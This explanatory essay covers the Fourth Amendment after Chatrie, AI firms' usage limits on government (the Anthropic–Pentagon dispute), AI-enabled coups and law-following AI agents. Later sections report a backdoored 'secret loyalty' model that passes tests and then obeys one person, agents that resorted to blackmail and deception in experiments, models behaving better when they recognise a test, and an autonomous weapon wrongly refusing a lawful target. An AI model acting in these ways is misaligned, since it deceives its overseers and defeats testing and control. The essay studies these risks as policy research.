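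Courts also disagree about searches of data the government already holds. The Second Circuit suggested in 2019 that each query for an American's information in the Section 702 database needs its own Fourth Amendment justification. The surveillance court has repeatedly held that these queries do not, because the program's other rules protect Americans enough. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* agrees with the surveillance court, partly because the data comes from targeting foreigners and so shows less of an American's life than a phone would.

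AI can expand what government surveillance finds. Older search engines find messages that contain the analyst's words. Those with a language model convert messages and queries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compare them. A search for people who are losing faith in the government could find messages that never mention it. Police are also adding AI to cameras. According to *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, they use it to patrol by video, search old footage and get alerts about unusual activity.

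In *Carpenter*, the Court reasoned that people had felt safe from constant tracking partly because following someone for weeks cost so much. Cheap AI analysis removes a similar protection for people whose data agencies already hold. When an agency had a million hours of footage and ten analysts, it could review so little that most people had little to fear. Extending *Carpenter* to cover AI analysis would be natural but difficult, because a court would have to say when combining many pieces of lawfully obtained information becomes an unlawful search. Kerr thinks no court can do this coherently, because how much a new fact reveals always depends on what else the government knows. *Chatrie* avoided the problem by protecting even a small amount of location data.

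### What the civil liberties groups want

The main civil liberties groups welcomed *Chatrie* but would go further than the ruling in different ways. The ACLU and EFF had filed a joint brief in the case. EFF's *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* (2026) praised the ruling that even short-term tracking is a search. EFF has long argued that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional, much as the Fifth Circuit held. EPIC (2026), a privacy group in Washington, also celebrated the ruling but noted that the lower courts still had to decide whether the warrant gave enough protection.

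Cato, a libertarian think tank, puts more weight on property. Gorsuch cited its brief, in which Cato said more than half of states treat digital records as personal property. That approach would protect Alito's examples more easily, since a person can own a search history as well as a location history. It might offer less protection against data brokers. Gorsuch relied partly on Google's promise to protect users' data from unauthorized disclosure, and an app whose terms let it sell the data makes no such promise. Kerr rejects this approach because he thinks private contracts can neither create nor remove Fourth Amendment rights.

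The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, has focused on pressing Congress to require a warrant for searching Americans' messages under Section 702 and to ban agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The ACLU, EFF and EPIC have also supported such a ban. The House passed one in April 2024, but it did not become law. Legislation would have a clear advantage over lawsuits, because people can rarely challenge a purchase they don't know about.

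### Limits in AI companies' contracts

Companies sometimes restrain police when the law does not. Google helped design the three-step process for geofence warrants used in *Chatrie*, and officers shortened their list after it objected. In July 2025, a year before the Court ruled, Google moved Location History onto users' phones and said it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

AI companies also restrict what customers may do with their models. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibited predictive policing and tracking people without their consent. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, and predicting crimes solely from someone's profile, much as the EU AI Act does. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Google then dropped a broader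 pledge not to build surveillance tools that violate international norms. Governments often negotiate their own terms, so these published policies may not apply to them.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused in February. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that using Anthropic's model, Claude, in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

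The Pentagon used two legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing its views on AI. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

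The case for the Pentagon is that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should choose among lawful uses, rather than Anthropic's unelected executives. A further argument is that an army cannot rely on a tool its maker might secretly restrict. The case for Anthropic is that the law permits a great deal. If buying Americans' location data is legal, an "any lawful use" clause would allow an AI agent to analyze all of it. A company that objects can decline to sell its product for that purpose, and the government can buy another one.

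Anthropic stated its prohibitions openly in terms that the Pentagon could read and reject, which is different from secretly tampering with a model. Katsas's worry about tampering is a reason to inspect the software or change suppliers, and it would apply to any AI company. But the Pentagon is right that it is strange for a company to set a limit on government surveillance, because Anthropic could drop its prohibitions at any time and a competitor could offer the Pentagon better terms.

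OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon after Anthropic refused. Following a backlash in March 2026, it changed the agreement to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using purchased data. The new terms cover a practice that *Chatrie* did not restrict, but only OpenAI could enforce them against the Pentagon. The people whose data brokers sell are not parties to the contract and would probably never learn of a breach.

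## AI agents in place of officials who can refuse orders, 2025 to now

Even if a contract or statute permits an order, the person who has to carry it out may refuse. A leader who wants to break the law therefore depends on many people. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have argued that AI agents could end this dependence.

### Coups without supporters

The most alarming version of the argument comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by a research group. It goes roughly like this:

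1. Nobody seizes or keeps power alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers.
2. Those people can refuse, go on strike or talk to the press. Coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions.
3. AI that could do their jobs would let a leader replace them.
4. Developers could build the replacements to obey one person.
5. That person could then take power without any human supporters.

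Forethought assumes AI that outperforms top human experts at planning and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. A plotter would not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept everyone else from intervening.

The fourth step is easier to doubt, and Forethought expects pressure for military AI to follow the law. But a president could insist that the systems obey the commander in chief, and during a war scare the army might buy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders. Forethought also worries that the head of an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty by having it trained to pass the army's tests and obey him later.

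On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later told the Constitutional Court that his commander had ordered him to pull lawmakers out of the building, and that he had told the troops following him not to cross a bridge on the way there. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law. When the court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

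Refusal can therefore matter even when it is only stalling, but one case isn't enough to tell how often it does. The soldiers did go to the parliament, crowds got in their way, and a better-prepared president might have found more willing officers. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and enough people cooperated in each of them. Still, AI agents in Colonel Cho's position would have stalled only if someone had designed them to.

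O'Keefe and colleagues, three of whom work at the Institute for Law & AI, make a less extreme argument that doesn't depend on a coup or robots. They think a government staffed by AI henchmen would be more prone to abuse at every level, including in state and local offices where nobody is plotting anything. Prison rules restrain guards far less than they should, but prisoners say the rules make a real difference to their lives. This scenario requires only software that can do office work and give orders, so it could happen much sooner.

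### A president's preferences in every office

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, describes how AI could strengthen a president who stays in office legally. He lists five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. Four would expand what a president can do. For example, AI could identify everyone who has overstayed a visa and start a case against each of them. The fifth would give the president control over how nearly three million federal employees make decisions.

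Presidents have never had full control of the executive branch. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, who was used to the Army, would give orders from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen." One person can't follow what millions of employees are doing, and the employees often don't know what the president wants.

Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. For example, an official at the Environmental Protection Agency might be drafting a rule on wetlands permits, a subject the president has never thought about. The official would submit the draft to the model, which would compare it with the president's statements on energy and suggest what the president would want. White House staff would occasionally show the president a sample of these answers and correct the model where it was wrong.

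In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith doubted that a model would soon be able to predict what a president would want. He and Rozenshtein discussed a second American strike on a boat in the campaign off Venezuela. President Trump had said he would not have wanted the second strike, but Rozenshtein suspected that Trump would have ordered it if he had expected no bad publicity. If two experts on the presidency can't tell what the president would have wanted, a model might not do much better.

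Rozenshtein replied that the model only has to guess better than today's officials and would matter most for minor decisions that never reach the White House. He gave asylum as an easy case, where an agency could score every application with a model and adjust the settings until it rejected almost everyone or almost no one.

That seems right about asylum, where the president would be choosing the policy. The wetlands rule is more troubling. If the president has no view on wetlands permits, the model has to make one up, and officials would then defer to a guess because it carried the president's name.

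Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by a group of legal scholars, suggests that AI agents would refuse fewer orders than human officials, since they have no career to protect and no fear that a later administration will prosecute them. They would also leak less, because agencies would build them to keep secrets. The public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. The scholars ask whether Congress could have AI systems report abuses to it automatically.

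AI agents could also act too quickly for courts to stop them. An injunction is often the best remedy against unlawful government action, but an agency whose AI agents could cancel 100,000 visas in an hour would finish before a judge had read the complaint. Victims would then have to seek damages, which are hard to get from the federal government. They might not know whom to sue, because an agent working online need not reveal that it works for the government.

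### Should the president have this much control?

Goldsmith's main reply is that voters elect the president, not the bureaucracy. He asked why the result should be called a dictatorship if the AI obeys the law. Presidents since Thomas Jefferson have tried to impose their will on the government, and career staff who stall can block lawful policies that people voted for. The Lawfare agenda concedes that enabling a president to carry out his program more effectively would have significant benefits.

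Rozenshtein answered that people should imagine a president they dislike holding the same power. He also thinks a balance among the president, Congress and the civil service may better express the public's will. He admitted that by this point the argument is about democratic theory.

Goldsmith is right that delaying a lawful order does not protect the Constitution. But the independence that lets staff delay a lawful order also lets them stall an illegal one, and no one has found a way to give human officials the ability to stall only illegal orders. That might be possible with AI agents, which is a large part of the appeal of law-following AI.

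The Supreme Court has meanwhile given the president more power over officials. On June 29, 2026, it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot require the president to have a good reason for firing members of the Federal Trade Commission. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent. According to *A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, it also embraced the unitary executive theory, under which the president must control everyone who exercises executive power.

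The Court did not decide whether the president can directly fire lower-ranking officers. Its reasoning may also threaten the job protections of ordinary civil servants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). If civil servants lost those protections, the president could more easily replace those who refused orders, so human officials would be a weaker check even without AI.

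### Can software hold an office?

The Constitution also controls who may exercise federal power. Under its Appointments Clause, the president appoints senior officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior officers," who work under senior officers. A person counts as an officer if they hold a continuing position and exercise significant authority under federal law.

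In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house judges were officers, so the commission itself should have appointed them instead of leaving the choice to agency staff. Lucia, who had challenged his judge's appointment, therefore got a new hearing before a different judge.

An AI agent that heard the same cases would exercise the same authority. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) asks but does not answer whether AI agents that replaced Cabinet members would be officers. A court might rule that only a person can hold an office, which would make the agent's decisions void. Or it might treat the agent as a tool of a properly appointed official who adopts its decisions, much as a judge signs an opinion that a clerk drafted.

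Agencies would prefer the second answer, but it is convincing only if the official really reviews the work, and someone who approves 5,000 decisions a day isn't really making them. DiNapoli adds that the president must exercise some powers personally. Justice Department lawyers have concluded, for example, that only the president may decide whether to approve a bill.

### DOGE as evidence

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led at the start of Trump's second term, is the nearest thing to a real test of these predictions. AI seems to have played a fairly small part in it. In his lecture, Rozenshtein said that DOGE had used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation, and had used AI to judge from replies to a later email whether their work was essential. He was more cautious when he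 spoke to Goldsmith, saying he did not know how far the analysis had got and that DOGE had been "a sort of shambles."

ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used an AI model to flag contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs for possible cancellation. The model badly overstated the value of some contracts. Staff at the department still decided which contracts to cancel.

People did most of what made DOGE powerful, and other people tried to stop them. David Lebryk, a senior career official at the Treasury, resisted giving DOGE access to the federal payment system and left in January 2025. DOGE staff got access soon after. In February, 21 technologists resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to compromise government systems, and DOGE continued without them. A federal judge in Maryland restricted DOGE's access to Social Security records, but the Supreme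 Court lifted the restriction in June 2025 while the lawsuit continued.

These refusals made DOGE's actions public but did not stop them, because the administration could find other people willing to carry them out. This is evidence that human refusal is not a strong check, at least where the law is disputed and the job needs only a few dozen people, far fewer than it takes to clear a parliament. AI might still have made a difference at the Treasury, because if software had granted access automatically, there would have been no resignation for reporters to cover.

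### Agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president in 2032 who is behind in the polls and secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. An AI henchman would carry out the order if it predicted that she would get away with it, while a law-following agent would refuse.

Most orders are less clear, so the agent needs a test of legality. O'Keefe and colleagues find it appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore the chance that someone would bribe the judge, hide the evidence or obtain a pardon, because none of these makes the act legal. Federal judges already make similar predictions when they apply state law that the state's highest court has not settled.

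The agent also has to know how much legal risk to accept. It would be absurd for it to refuse to work on a new permit rule because it saw a 30% chance that a court would strike the rule down, since agencies take such risks all the time. But a 30% chance that a killing was murder would be a very good reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow some legal risk and care most about the central parts of constitutional and criminal law.

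They think design in advance matters more for governments than for companies because governments are harder to punish afterwards. Lawsuits can ruin a company, but immunity protects the state and many of its officials, and a president can pardon federal crimes. Governments therefore already try to prevent abuses by screening and supervising the people they hire. AI agents make prevention more promising in one respect, because developers can shape how an agent behaves before it starts work.

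Enforcement would resemble a background check. Before using an agent in a sensitive job, such as policing or running a prison, an agency would have to show that the agent had reached a minimum score on a test of law-following. The law would bar agents that failed, as it bars some lawbreakers from some government jobs. Congress could build the rule into procurement, for instance by requiring the government to run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified agents. Judges could set aside orders that came from an AI henchman, and Congress could let the henchman's victims sue the federal government.

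O'Keefe and colleagues do not rule out a complete ban on AI agents in government, which some people would prefer, but they point out that the public would lose faster and better services, and that the government may need AI to supervise private AI systems. A ban also looks unlikely. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

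Senator Adam Schiff has proposed the HALO Act, which would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. It would also require detailed records of how the military chose its targets and would protect whistleblowers. The bill would keep a person who can refuse where lives are at stake, but agents that decide benefits or search records would need a different law.

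### Objections to law-following AI

The hardest objection is about whose reading of the law the agent should follow. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions that bind the executive branch, and the president can overrule it. If AI agents had to accept those opinions, one memo could make an illegal order look legal to all of them. This would not happen if agents instead predicted how courts would rule, but a president might argue that Congress cannot make his agents reject his interpretation of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that question open.

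*Slaughter* helps the president's side, because an agent that refused his order would be exercising executive power against his wishes. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedures Congress sets for agencies' work. A statute about which software the government may buy looks more like such a procedure than a limit on firing people. The president could also switch the agent off and give the job to a person, which is roughly the power he has over an official who refuses.

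Many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a judge, so an AI agent that relies on predicting court rulings would have no likely ruling to predict. When a case did reach court, a single district judge could change the behavior of every government AI agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a randomly chosen panel of district judges.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. If the law let police hold a suspect for 48 hours without charge, an agent that followed only the letter might release the suspect after 47 hours and immediately order a new arrest. An agent that followed the spirit would have to work out the limit's purpose, which requires the value judgments that law-following AI was supposed to avoid. An agent that predicted how courts would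 rule would combine letter and spirit however judges do. The objection shows that law-following can't be purely mechanical, but the order to assassinate a rival breaks the law on either reading.

An agent can also refuse too often. O'Keefe and colleagues' account of the Cambridge workshop describes an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target, endangering the soldiers who rely on it. Scholars at the workshop also warned about perfect compliance, since people resent strict enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. The answer to both problems is to be strict about a few fundamental laws and looser about the rest, but this gives little guidance on targeting, where wrongly refusing and wrongly attacking can both kill people.

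Law-following AI would refuse illegal orders, but it would not refuse legal orders on grounds of conscience, as a human official might. In Rozenshtein's visa example, Congress wrote harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases. A human official told to pursue every case might balk, but a law-following agent would have no legal reason to refuse. Forethought similarly warns that some steps towards a coup may be legal.

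Some of the workshop's participants worried that giving AI agents legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build the agents. The proposal keeps those companies liable, so the worry is mainly political.

Hernandez Delgado's more serious objection is that nobody knows how to train an agent to obey the law reliably. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, AI agents resorted to blackmail and deception without being told to, often despite explicit instructions not to. Other research found that models can recognize a test and behave better during it, so an agent might break the law after deployment even if it followed the law in testing. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will not follow the law by default. Hernandez Delgado would add monitoring after deployment and restrictions on what the agent can do.

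Models know more law than they did in 2022, when the best grade OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got on a law school exam was a B. Three years later, OpenAI's o3 got several A+ grades, as O'Keefe and colleagues note. But these exams don't measure whether a model would refuse an illegal order from its boss. A useful test would give the model an official's job and a realistic mix of lawful and unlawful orders, then count the unlawful orders it obeyed and the lawful ones it refused.

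The test would have to be very good, because copies of a model tend to fail together. Some of a thousand officers may refuse an illegal order, but a thousand copies of one model will probably all make the same choice. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several companies and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup, which would limit the damage if one company's model obeyed illegal orders.
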